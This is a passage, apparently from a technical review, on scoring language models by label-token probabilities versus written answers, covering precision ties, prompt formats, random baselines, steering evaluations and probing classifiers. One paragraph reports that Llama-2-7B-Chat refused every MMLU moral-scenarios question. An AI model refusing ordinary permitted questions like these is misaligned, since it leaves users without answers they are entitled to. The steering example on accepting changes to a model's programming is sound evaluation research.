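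The lowest average label probability that Pecher and colleagues report is 0.00001, which is still too high for float16 to round to zero. However, Guo, Zhang and colleagues scored misspaced answer letters, and the most probable letter was nearly always the right option when the note contained the answer. In float16, the four probabilities would typically all have been rounded to zero, and a scorer that takes the first of several tied labels would have answered "A".

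Ties could also explain why LLaMA-2 always answers "negative". Pecher and colleagues list that label first, so it could win ties, and a logit gap of 0.02 is smaller than one bfloat16 step for any logit above 4. But the published averages are equally consistent with a tiny, constant preference for "negative".

An evaluator can avoid the zeros by comparing the logits directly, or by converting them to float32 before calculating log-probabilities. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends the same conversion for models that rank search results, where 16-bit scores create ties between documents with different logits. The conversion cannot undo earlier rounding, so if 18.27 and 18.30 have both become 18.25, they are still equal in float32.

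## Do instruction prompts give more reliable scores than minimal prompts?

In the tests by Pecher and colleagues, naming the task and the labels nearly always raised the label mass but affected accuracy much less consistently. The table gives label-token accuracy for the three base models, averaged over ten prompts of each format, with the standard deviation across prompts after the ±. Cells with two figures give the averages for the prompts with lower and higher label probabilities, and the overall mean lies between them.

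| Base model | Test set | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 69.2% ± 7.3 | 85.4% ± 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | 43.6% ± 14.4 | 57.0% ± 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AG News | 65.9% to 75.0% | 62.9% ± 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SST-2 | 82.6% ± 5.1 | 77.6% ± 11.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | MMLU | 24.2% to 45.5% | 43.2% to 45.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | AG News | 53.5% to 72.3% | 42.9% ± 7.6 |
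| LLaMA-2-13B | SST-2 | 68.0% to 78.8% | 60.9% to 78.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MMLU | 22.9% to 47.5% | 39.0% to 42.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | AG News | 49.8% to 65.0% | 45.7% to 51.9% |

With instruction prompts instead of minimal ones, base LLaMA-3.1 gained 16 points on SST-2 and 13 on MMLU, and its accuracy varied less from prompt to prompt. But instruction prompts did worse on AG News for all three models, and on SST-2 for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2.

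### A few weak prompts account for much of the difference

The three minimal MMLU prompts that left base LLaMA-3.1 near chance averaged 22.4%. The other seven averaged 52.7%, only 4.3 points below the instruction prompts. Dropping the three weak prompts would therefore have achieved about two thirds of the gain from instructions. It would also have reduced the standard deviation across minimal prompts from 14.4 points to 4.6.

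LLaMA-3.2's 5-point drop in accuracy on SST-2 has a similar explanation, with the formats reversed. The published means imply that each format had seven prompts in the group with higher label probabilities and three in the other. The groups of seven were almost equally accurate, at 85.5% for minimal prompts and 84.3% for instruction prompts. The three weaker instruction prompts averaged only 62.0%, compared with 76.0% for the three weaker minimal ones, which accounts for 4.2 of the 5 points. For LLaMA-2, the better groups tied at 78.8% and only the weaker groups differed. With ten prompts per format, a 5-point difference may depend on which prompts the researchers happened to choose.

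The instruction prompts are also more alike. All ten for SST-2 list "negative" before "positive" and end with "Sentence:", the review and "Sentiment:". All ten for MMLU end with "Answer:". The ten minimal SST-2 prompts each have a different lead-in. Label-token scoring uses the position right after the last word of the prompt, so changing that word probably matters more than rephrasing an instruction several lines earlier. The small deviation of 0.6 points on MMLU may come partly from the shared ending. But a shared ending doesn't guarantee stable results, since LLaMA-3.2's accuracy on SST-2 still had a deviation of 11.9 points across the instruction prompts.

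### Why AG News got worse

Weak prompts cannot explain the AG News results, because instruction prompts lowered accuracy in both groups for every base model. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the dataset and the models may explain the results, but the label probabilities suggest a more specific cause.

Science and technology is one of four equally frequent topics, so an accurate scorer should choose it for about a quarter of the articles. Its share of the average label mass fell from 16% with minimal prompts to 10% with instruction prompts for base LLaMA-3.1, from 36% to 7% for LLaMA-3.2, and from 3% to 1% for LLaMA-2. A scorer that never chose this topic could be at most 75% accurate.

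The mismatch in the label's name could have caused part of the loss on AG News. If the scored token was "science", the instruction prompts raised the probability of the other three scored labels by listing them, but did not list "science". Minimal prompts name no labels, so the mismatch would not hurt them as much. That part of the loss would then come from an error in the set-up, not from the instructions.

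That would be only part of the loss, however. Base LLaMA-3.2 was only 42.9% accurate with instruction prompts, far below 75%. The label "world" had 9% of its average label mass with minimal prompts and 51% with instruction prompts. "World" comes first in the instruction prompts' list of topics, and it was the most probable label on average for all three base models. The models may have favoured the first label in the list, although on SST-2 the first label, "negative", had the lower average for LLaMA-3.1 and LLaMA-3.2. Shuffling the list would separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

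### What instruction tuning changes

Pecher and colleagues also ran the instruction-tuned version of each model. They report that instruction tuning raised average accuracy by about 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 points with instruction prompts, across both label-token and generation scoring. They attribute the larger gains mainly to cases where the base model had done badly with an instruction.

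For LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU with instruction prompts, tuning raised label-token accuracy from 57.0% to 68.9%, with a deviation of only 0.7 points. With minimal prompts, the mean rose from 43.6% to 51.2%, and the deviation rose from 14.4 to 20.7 points. Some minimal prompts may still have scored near chance while the rest improved. If the same three prompts stayed at about 22%, the other seven must have averaged about 64%. The score from any one minimal prompt was therefore harder to predict after tuning.

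On SST-2 with minimal prompts, tuning raised accuracy from 69.2% to 84.8% but halved the label mass. The preference for "positive" also weakened, from 3.0 times the average probability of "negative" in the base model to 1.8 times in the tuned one. Reduced label bias may not be the main reason for the gain, because correcting the base model for the preference it showed on an empty review raised accuracy by only about one point.

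The chat template had the opposite effect on MMLU, where adding it to the instruction prompts raised the tuned model's label mass but lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 63.5%. In both cases, label mass and accuracy moved in opposite directions, even though the questions were the same and the model was the same or similar.

### An earlier test on models of the GPT-3 era

Before the work on minimal prompts, Holtzman and colleagues proposed that synonyms take probability away from the correct answer. If they do, a prompt that moves this probability back onto the permitted answers should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*.

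Their measure, "probability mass on answer choices", is the label mass applied to complete answers. They compared three formats, illustrated here with a question that begins "kinetics change stored energy into motion and":

- The question-only prompt contains nothing else, and the scorer compares the probabilities of "snacks", "naps", "kites" and "warmth" as continuations.
- The listed prompt adds "answer choices: snacks, naps, kites, or warmth", and the scorer still compares the words.
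- The lettered prompt puts each option on its own line after a letter from A to D, and the scorer compares the letters.

Three of the six models had, as far as is publicly known, been trained only to predict text: OpenAI's curie and davinci (GPT-3 models with about 6.7 and 175 billion parameters) and Meta's OPT 30B. Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 had further training. The questions came from MMLU (1,140 questions, 20 from each subject), OpenbookQA (500 questions on elementary science) and CommonsenseQA (500 everyday questions with five options). Each prompt contained zero, one, two, four or eight solved examples.

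### When synonyms cannot change the answer

Nobody can list every synonym of an answer, so Wiegreffe and colleagues derived a limit on how much synonyms can distort the result. Let p₁ be the probability of the most probable answer, p₂ that of the second most probable, and m the label mass. All other strings have a total probability of 1 − m.

In the worst case for the leading answer, every one of those strings is a synonym of the runner-up. Counting them all in its favour would raise the runner-up to p₂ + (1 − m). The leading answer still wins if p₁ is larger than this, so synonyms cannot change the choice when

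1 − m < p₁ − p₂

A third answer cannot overtake the top answer either, because it starts no higher than the runner-up. In an example from the paper, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The label mass is 0.90, so even if "puddle" received the remaining 0.10, it would reach only 0.45.

One can also write the condition with label shares. Since p₁ − p₂ = m(q₁ − q₂), it becomes

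m > 1 / (1 + q₁ − q₂)

The difference between two shares cannot exceed one, so the condition can hold only when the label mass is above 0.5. With minimal prompts and no solved examples, the average masses that Pecher and colleagues measured are all below 0.25, so the condition fails on a typical item. Even at 0.53, base LLaMA-3.1's average on SST-2 with instruction prompts, the leading label would need a share of about 0.94 to meet the condition. An item can fail the condition without synonyms having changed the answer, because most of the remaining probability may belong to words that express no answer or to synonyms of the answer that already leads.

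With one solved example in the prompt, fewer than 4% of the MMLU questions met the condition in the question-only format for every model Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, compared with 78% to 100% with lettered options. For the three models with further training, two examples ruled out any effect of synonyms on at least 95% of the questions in each dataset. If synonyms had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen for all six models.

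### Label mass rose for every model, but accuracy did not

The table gives accuracy on MMLU with one solved example, followed by the average label mass in brackets. Chance is 25%.

| Model | Question only | Options listed | Options lettered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9% (0.03) | 30.8% (0.71) | 27.3% (0.98) |
| curie | 34.2% (0.03) | 31.2% (0.58) | 26.4% (0.99) |
| davinci | 38.5% (0.04) | 38.1% (0.80) | 41.2% (0.99) |
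| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1% (0.03) | 38.6% (0.85) | 40.1% (0.98) |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2% (0.03) | 52.9% (0.93) | 54.3% (0.99) |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5% (0.05) | 64.4% (0.95) | 65.3% (1.00) |

Lettered options moved nearly all the probability onto the labels for every model. Compared with the question-only format, accuracy rose by about 20 points for FLAN-T5, 18 for text-davinci-003, and 2 or 3 for the two davinci models, but fell almost to chance for OPT 30B and curie. With eight examples, synonyms could have changed curie's answer on at most 6.4% of MMLU questions, but its accuracy was only 27.1%.

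The losses were larger on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%. With one example, OPT 30B scored 57.4% from the question alone, 35.4% with the options listed and 18.4% when it answered by letter. The first two formats score the same answer texts, so listing the options lowered accuracy by 22 points. A model that tends to repeat words from the prompt could give all five options a higher probability, including the four wrong ones. In the lettered format, the model must also connect each letter with the answer beside it.

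Wiegreffe and colleagues then correlated label mass with accuracy across the fifteen combinations of format and number of examples.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| davinci | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

OPT 30B, like curie, had negative correlations on all three datasets. The sign depends on both the model and the dataset, since both davinci models had positive correlations on MMLU and OpenbookQA but negative ones on CommonsenseQA.

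Wiegreffe and colleagues call these figures Spearman rank correlations, but some of them do not match the accuracies in their own tables. The rank correlation of the published averages is about 0.94 for FLAN-T5 on MMLU and about 0.69 for davinci. They report 0.45 for davinci, which matches the ordinary linear correlation. A linear correlation depends heavily on the wide gap in label mass between the question-only format and the other two. The coefficients therefore mostly reflect whether a model did better or worse when it could see the options, and the fifteen points provide less evidence than they appear to.

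Within the question-only format, label mass and accuracy rose together even for the models with negative correlations. On CommonsenseQA, adding eight examples to the prompt raised curie's label mass from 0.0015 to 0.084 and its accuracy from 47.2% to 62.3%. OPT 30B's label mass rose from 0.0005 to 0.087 and its accuracy from 53.2% to 64.0%. Pecher and colleagues also found that label probability rose with accuracy within each format but not reliably between formats. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of raising label mass, so this pattern is probably not specific to either study.

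### Options raise the mass, and the question raises accuracy

Wiegreffe and colleagues also took the prompt apart to find out what each piece contributes. They gave the models no solved examples and compared four prompts: a bare question mark, the options alone, the question alone, and both together. These are averages over the models on MMLU:

- Adding the options to the bare question mark raised the label mass from 0 to 0.67, while accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 30.1%.
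- Adding the question raised accuracy by 11.9 points on average, but raised the label mass by only 0.03.

In p = m · q, the options mostly affect m, the total probability the labels receive, and the question mostly affects q, how the labels divide it. Label-token scoring uses only q. The options alone carry a little information about the answer, since they give 30.1% accuracy and guessing would give 25%, perhaps because some wrong options look implausible even without the question.

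The same division helps explain why an instruction can fail in classification. Listing "world; sports; business; technology" makes at least some of these words likely, whatever the article is about. Whether the article's content then determines which label is most likely depends on the model.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

For models trained only to predict text, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and correcting for how likely each answer is in general. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend lettered options and no correction. They warn that they had no directly comparable base and tuned versions of the same model. FLAN-T5 had seen OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA in training, so its high scores on them could partly reflect that training rather than the prompt format.

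Some later base models work well without the question-only format. Base LLaMA-3.1 gained 16 points on SST-2 when the prompt named the labels, and it scores above 60% on MMLU when the scorer compares letters. So models without instruction tuning don't all fail the way curie and OPT 30B did. Models seem to become able to use listed options as training improves.

The closest recent comparison, in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The paper is a wider study of how to evaluate base models during training, and it compares the question-only and lettered formats in Finnish and all three formats in Norwegian. It uses 2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of a single language, and three larger multilingual models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

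Qian and colleagues asked which prompt format gives the most useful scores during training, judged by whether scores rise as training goes on, stand clear of chance, and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They did not measure label mass or ask which format gives the highest accuracy. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice. For the small models, the question-only format won 76% of its comparisons and the lettered format won 20%. For the larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. Judged only by whether scores rise during training, the lettered format went from 2% for the small models to 30% for the larger ones. For the larger models in Norwegian, listing the options without letters did best on average. Qian and colleagues treat the change with scale as suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

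Of the measures compared for the small models, the raw probability of the correct answer was the most informative. It won 93% of its comparisons, and accuracy won 6%. The paper attributes the difference to accuracy being all or nothing: if the correct answer's probability rises steadily, accuracy doesn't change until that probability is higher than every other answer's. The raw probability also includes the label mass, which accuracy ignores. Label mass can therefore be useful for tracking a model's training, even though it is a poor basis for choosing between prompt formats.

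In newer models too, the prompt still influences answers when nearly all the probability is on the labels. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) measured how features of the prompt change models' answers to psychological questionnaires with ordered response options. Most model families put 10% to 15% of their probability outside the permitted answers, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 models put more than 30% there. The Qwen3 models of the same sizes put less than 2.2% there, but their answers still varied strongly with the prompt.

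Naming the permitted answers therefore reliably raises label mass, but its effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. That effect can change comparisons between models as well as individual scores. On MMLU with one solved example, davinci beat FLAN-T5 by 4 points when both saw only the question, and lost by 13 points when both saw lettered options. In the Norwegian tests, Qian and colleagues ranked six models under two set-ups that differed in prompt format, measure and three other choices. The two rankings were largely opposite, and the training text that ranked best under one set-up ranked last under the other.

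## Does label-token scoring overstate what a model can do?

Pecher and colleagues warn that choosing between very unlikely labels may lead to "an overestimation of the LLM's capabilities", and one pair of their results seems to confirm it. With minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1 classifies 69.2% of SST-2 sentences correctly by label-token scoring and 4.1% by generation scoring, which searches the model's output for a label. The first figure suggests a mediocre but working classifier, but anyone relying on the model's output would rarely get a correct label.

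"Capability" can mean what a model writes in response to a particular prompt, which matters to people who will use the output. It can also mean which texts the model could tell apart if asked in a suitable way, which matters to researchers studying what a base model has learned. Base models given minimal prompts score much higher on label tokens than on their written answers, while instruction-tuned models often score lower on label tokens. Neither comparison establishes which texts a model could tell apart if asked differently.

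The 4.1% is weak evidence about that ability, because the minimal prompts contain no request for a label. On AG News, adding two labeled examples per class to the minimal prompts raised the same model's generation score from 3.5% to 74.3%. Eight examples may teach a model something about the four topics, but hardly enough to explain a 71-point gain, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

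A generation score also mixes two quantities:

generation score = share of texts that get a class × accuracy on those texts

A model could score 4.1% by naming a class for 4.1% of the sentences and always being right, or by naming a class for 8.2% and being right half the time. Pecher and colleagues do not separately report how often the model names a class and how often the class it names is correct.

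### Guessing explains about half of the gap

Label-token scoring gives a guesser 50% on two equally frequent classes, whereas generation scoring gives nothing for a text without a label. To remove the credit for guessing, suppose that a model knows the class of a fraction s of the texts and picks one of K labels at random for the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/K, and solving for s gives

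s = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For an accuracy of 69.2% on two classes, s is 38.4%. Lucky guesses would account for the other 30.8 points, a little under half of the 65-point gap between the label score and the generation score.

The correction can also reverse comparisons between test sets. With its weakest minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1 was 65.9% accurate on AG News, which looks worse than 69.2% on SST-2. But chance is only 25% on AG News, so the corrected figure is 54.5%. The model's 43.6% on MMLU becomes 24.8%.

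The formula describes an idealised model that is certain about some sentences and guesses on the rest. A real model may instead have weak evidence about every sentence and reach the same accuracy. The correction also makes no sense for a generation score, where a model gets no credit if it doesn't produce a label. Applying it there would turn 4.1% into −92%.

For multiple-choice tests with K options, the chance accuracy of 1/K can be too low a baseline. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that one can often pick the correct option on popular benchmarks without seeing the question. The models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested also beat chance on MMLU without seeing the question. This inflates a score whether the evaluator compares letter probabilities or reads a written letter, so the problem comes from the test format rather than from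 label-token scoring.

### Choosing the best of several prompts

An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best result gives luck ten chances. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right, the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

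(1/n) Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], where the sum runs over k from 0 to n

If ten guessers each label 100 two-class items at random, the best of them scores 57.5% on average, instead of the 50% expected from a single guesser. On the 872 sentences of the SST-2 validation set, the best of ten averages about 52.6%. A single guesser has a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 items right, but the best of ten has a 25% chance. On 872 items, even the best of ten would almost never reach 60%.

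Yauney and Mimno applied the stricter baseline to six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 small tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples. Of 288 best results, 255 beat ordinary chance but only 199 beat the expected score of the best random guesser, so 22% of the apparent successes failed the stricter test. In two published sets of experiments that they reanalysed, with ten prompts each, the share was smaller, at 3.3% and 6.0%.

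Of the chosen prompts, 73% also beat chance on new items. The stricter baseline separated these prompts from the failures better than the ordinary chance baseline did (an AUC of 0.80 against 0.67). Its yes-or-no predictions were slightly less accurate overall (79% against 82%) because it rejected some prompts that did work.

None of this inflates the 69.2%, which is an average over ten prompts. The best of those prompts probably scored around 80%, judging by the standard deviation of 7 points. Chance variation in a sample of 872 sentences has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so most of the best prompt's lead over the average would be real. If its score held up on new sentences, 80% would be a fair estimate of what the model can do with a good prompt, but it would overstate what a user gets from an arbitrary one.

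### Credit for answers the model would not give

A chat model may refuse a question and still get a label score for it. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the written answer for six chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, so its written score was zero. Label-token scoring still picked a letter for each question and gave credit when the letter was right. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the same model refused up to about half, depending on the instruction.

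Label-token scoring can also overstate a model's accuracy when users sample its answers at random. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to measure whether models misgender people, analyses how often a sampled output disagrees with a probability-based choice. They disagree more often when the most likely token is less dominant. Suppose a model always writes one of two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every text. Label-token scoring is then 100% accurate, but a user who samples one answer per text gets the right label only 60% of the time. Pecher and colleagues always took the most probable token, so sampling did not contribute to the gap they found.

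Work on steering may look like another case. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, for example to make it more truthful. They often measure the effect by how much the probability of the desired option rises on multiple-choice questions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that success on such questions does not necessarily carry over to open conversation. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its own programming and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model wrote "(A) Yes, I authorize this change". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

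This does not show that label scores overstate the effects of steering. Both replies are generated text, so the example compares two question formats, and it uses only one question. In their wider tests, Pres and colleagues measured the likelihood of complete answers written by GPT-4. Inference-Time Intervention, one of the two steering methods they tested, made truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely, as intended. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method used in the example about tone, had weak or mixed effects on most behaviours. They did not calculate label scores on the same prompts.

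Another of their examples suggests that a model's written answer can hide the effect of steering. They steered the model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter option" and would wait. But when it wrote "latter", that token and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Without steering, none of the ten most likely tokens at that position favoured the short-term option. "Latter" and "immediate" were also likely tokens, so the example doesn't show whether very small label probabilities are reliable.

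### The written score can be too low

The 65-point gap on SST-2 overstates the difference if generation scoring misses valid answers. A base model may answer correctly and then continue with another example that has a different label. Pecher and colleagues' rule would then not count the correct answer.

Something similar probably happened on MMLU. Base LLaMA-3.2 reached 49.5% by label-token scoring with instruction prompts and two solved examples per class, but the examples cut its generation score from 34.0% to 1.7%. A model that has just read several solved questions is likely to answer the last one and start another, so the search finds several option letters. The search can also give the model undue credit, because it looks for capital letters as separate words and would count the article in "A good question" as option A.

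Spaces at the end of the prompts may also have lowered the scores for written answers. In early tests for *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found that several base models struggled when the prompt ended in a space and often stopped without writing anything. Most of Pecher and colleagues' prompts end in a space, which might help explain why base LLaMA-2 scored 0.24% on SST-2 by generation with instruction prompts, lower than its 3.2% with minimal prompts. Its label-token accuracy with the same instruction prompts was above 60% even in the weaker group.

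Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that string matching may underestimate models. They cite *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), which found that traditional ways of scoring multiple-choice answers can underestimate them. After checking outputs by hand, Pecher and colleagues judged the effect too small to justify using a model as grader, which could add its own biases. They don't report how many valid answers their string matching missed.

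The measured error can be large. Wang and colleagues had people label chat models' replies to survey questions. String matching assigned the right option to only 55% of the replies. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 72% right when given four solved examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies. More recent models need less help. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that even small ones, given a reference answer, agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with each other.

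### When label scores fall below written ones

Despite these weaknesses, generation scoring sometimes gives the higher score in Pecher and colleagues' results. The table gives averages over ten prompts. "Template" means they also used the model's chat template.

| Model and prompts | Test set | Label-token scoring | Generation scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 base, minimal | SST-2 | 69.2% | 4.1% |
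| LLaMA-3.1 base, instruction | SST-2 | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 tuned, instruction | AG News | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1 tuned, instruction, template | AG News | 65.7% | 77.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 tuned, minimal, template | MMLU | 47.8% | 68.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2 tuned, instruction, template | AG News | 37.2% | 48.7% |
| LLaMA-2 tuned, instruction, template | AG News | 24.7% | 75.5% |

The large gap for base LLaMA-3.1 shrinks to 13 points once the prompt asks for a label. For the tuned models with a chat template, label scoring understates the accuracy of their written answers by 11 to 51 points. The tuned LLaMA-2 has the largest of these gaps. Its label score was 24.7%, and it apparently gave every article the same label. Yet it wrote the right topic for three quarters of the articles, so the low score must come from how or where the scorer read the probabilities.

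Reading the wrong position is a common cause of scoring errors, because replies often don't begin with the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the examples "I believe the answer is A" and "A possible answer could be C".

Wang and colleagues compared the most probable answer letter with the written answer for six chat models released in 2023. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral. All six models scored lower by letter probability than by written answer, by 6.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 7.4 for the 13-billion-parameter one, and less than 2 for the others. The two methods can give different answers even when their accuracies are similar. For one Mistral model, the accuracies were only 0.4 points apart, but the answers differed on 10.2% of questions.

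*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, found a larger loss for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by letter probability and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma usually began its replies by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. Llama 2 always began with a space. Scoring the later position, where the letter appeared, made the choices somewhat more stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but still less stable than the written answers.

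Newer models that start with the requested letter show little of this mismatch. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer reading questions about 240 passages, and the most probable letter matched the written answer whenever the researchers could extract one. Marcuzzo and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in accuracy for GPT-4o on fables. The 2024 mismatch rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but a mismatch can still occur whenever a model starts its response with something other than its answer.

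### How much of the prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer?

If label scores sometimes fall to chance for a model that knows the answers, they will also make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this with twelve prompt templates that differed in wording and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. They scored multiple-choice questions once by comparing the options' likelihoods and once by having Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the written answers against the correct ones.

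On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.90 by likelihood, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Its written answers averaged 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and using GPT-4o-mini as the grader gave the same average. The likelihood score was therefore about right with the best template and no better than guessing with the worst. The standard deviation would be 0.28 if nine templates had scored 0.90 and three 0.25, or the reverse, so likelihood scoring may have worked well with some templates and failed completely with others. Hua and colleagues do not report whether the scored tokens matched each template's option format, and a mismatch would produce this pattern.

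They also write that the judged scores varied by 0.17, which cannot be right. Twelve scores with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

Likelihood scoring also ranked four open models inconsistently, with an average rank correlation between templates of 0.30, compared with 0.92 for the judged answers. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, judging the answers raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50. Likelihood scoring therefore caused a large part of the inconsistency, but replacing it did not make the rankings stable on every test. The problem also did not affect every model, since Qwen2 7B's scores varied little on ARC-Challenge under either method.

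Average accuracy can also stay steady across templates while individual answers change. People checked Gemma's replies to 50 questions from each test set under all twelve templates. Whether the reply was correct depended on the template for 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fits the average accuracy better than it fits these individual answers.

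### What do classifiers inside the model prove?

Written answers give only a lower limit on how well a model could tell the classes apart, so Pecher and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. They used as many labelled training texts as test texts, put each one into the prompt and recorded the activations. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on the test texts.

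Under both prompt formats, the classifiers on the middle layers did nearly as well as when the prompts contained solved examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell to about chance in the last layers. The exception was LLaMA-2, whose accuracy fell earlier and was around chance on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the tasks internally and that vague prompts reduce accuracy mainly in the layers near the output.

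A successful classifier shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the class. The model may not use this information, though, and may not have worked out the class itself. The classifier learned from hundreds of labelled texts, while the label scorer had none. On SST-2 and AG News, accuracy was already high in the lower layers, where the network has done little processing, so words such as "superb" or "striker" could be enough to identify the class. A classifier trained on the words alone would show how much the model adds, but Pecher and colleagues do not report one.

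MMLU is a better test because the words of a question do not give away which letter is correct. The middle layers of LLaMA-3.1 contained information about the correct letter, which supports the claim of hidden ability. But the prompt also mattered most here. Classifier accuracy was clearly higher for instruction prompts, so the ability depended at least partly on how the model was prompted.

A classifier that fails proves even less. On MMLU, the LLaMA-2 classifiers stayed around chance, but label-token scoring of the base model with instruction prompts was 41.6% accurate. The fall in the classifiers' accuracy in the last layers is also not good evidence that the models lose track of the class before the output. The gap between two label logits is a weighted sum of the final internal state, and for base LLaMA-3.1 its sign alone classified SST-2 sentences well above chance with both kinds of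 prompt. If the last activations tested were the ones that feed the output layer, a good linear classifier existed and the training did not find it, perhaps because of the number or scale of the activations.

### Ranking whole statements

One can also look for knowledge that a model does not express in its answers without training a classifier. Bondielli and colleagues turned each option of a multiple-choice question into a full statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. They then took the statement with the lowest perplexity, which is the one whose tokens the model finds most predictable on average:

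perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs over the N tokens

One study tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 questions. Small models were often substantially better at ranking statements than at writing the correct letter, so their written answers understated what they could tell apart. Large models did far better when they wrote the letter. Ranking performance improved only slowly with model size, and instruction tuning changed it little. Ranking performance is therefore not an upper limit on a model's ability either, and it also depends on how natural each statement sounds.

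For 51 of the models, they also scored the options as continuations of a prompt that contained the question and all the options, which is much closer to label-token scoring. These scores rose with model size about as fast as the accuracy of written answers, with no significant difference between the slopes. This is evidence against the idea that option scores generally outpace the accuracy of written answers. However, the correlation between the two was only 0.54, and some of it must come from both rising with size, so one score is a poor guide to the other for an individual model.

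## Which remedies help?

A remedy improves label-token accuracy only if it changes the labels' probabilities relative to one another. Raising the label mass, which is their total probability, doesn't by itself change which label has the highest probability. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, rescaling the label probabilities, reading them at a different position, and replacing them with a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

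| Remedy | Label mass | How it can change the answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | Usually rises | The model sees the task and the labels | A few labelled texts |
| Calibration | Stays the same | Multiplies each label's probability by a fixed factor | A run on an empty or neutral text |
| Prefill | Usually rises | Scores the label after a lead-in within the reply | Control over the start of the reply |
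| Chat template | Rises or falls | Scores the first token of a reply | A model trained on that template |
| Placeholder tokens | Rises or falls | Scores the label after a run of filler tokens | A suitable reading position |
| Hidden-state classifier | Plays no part | Ignores the label tokens | Labelled texts and access to the model's internals |

### Solved examples

Two solved examples per class helped most when the prompt had not named the labels. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, adding them to minimal prompts raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on SST-2 from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 4.0 points to 0.4. The label mass rose from 0.012 to 0.34. The examples also removed most of the model's bias toward "positive", whose average probability fell from 1.8 times that of "negative" to slightly below it.

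The table gives more of their label-token accuracies, without examples before the arrow and with examples after it.

| Model | Test set | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | MMLU | 51.2% ± 20.7 → 66.7% ± 2.4 | 68.9% ± 0.7 → 69.4% ± 0.2 |
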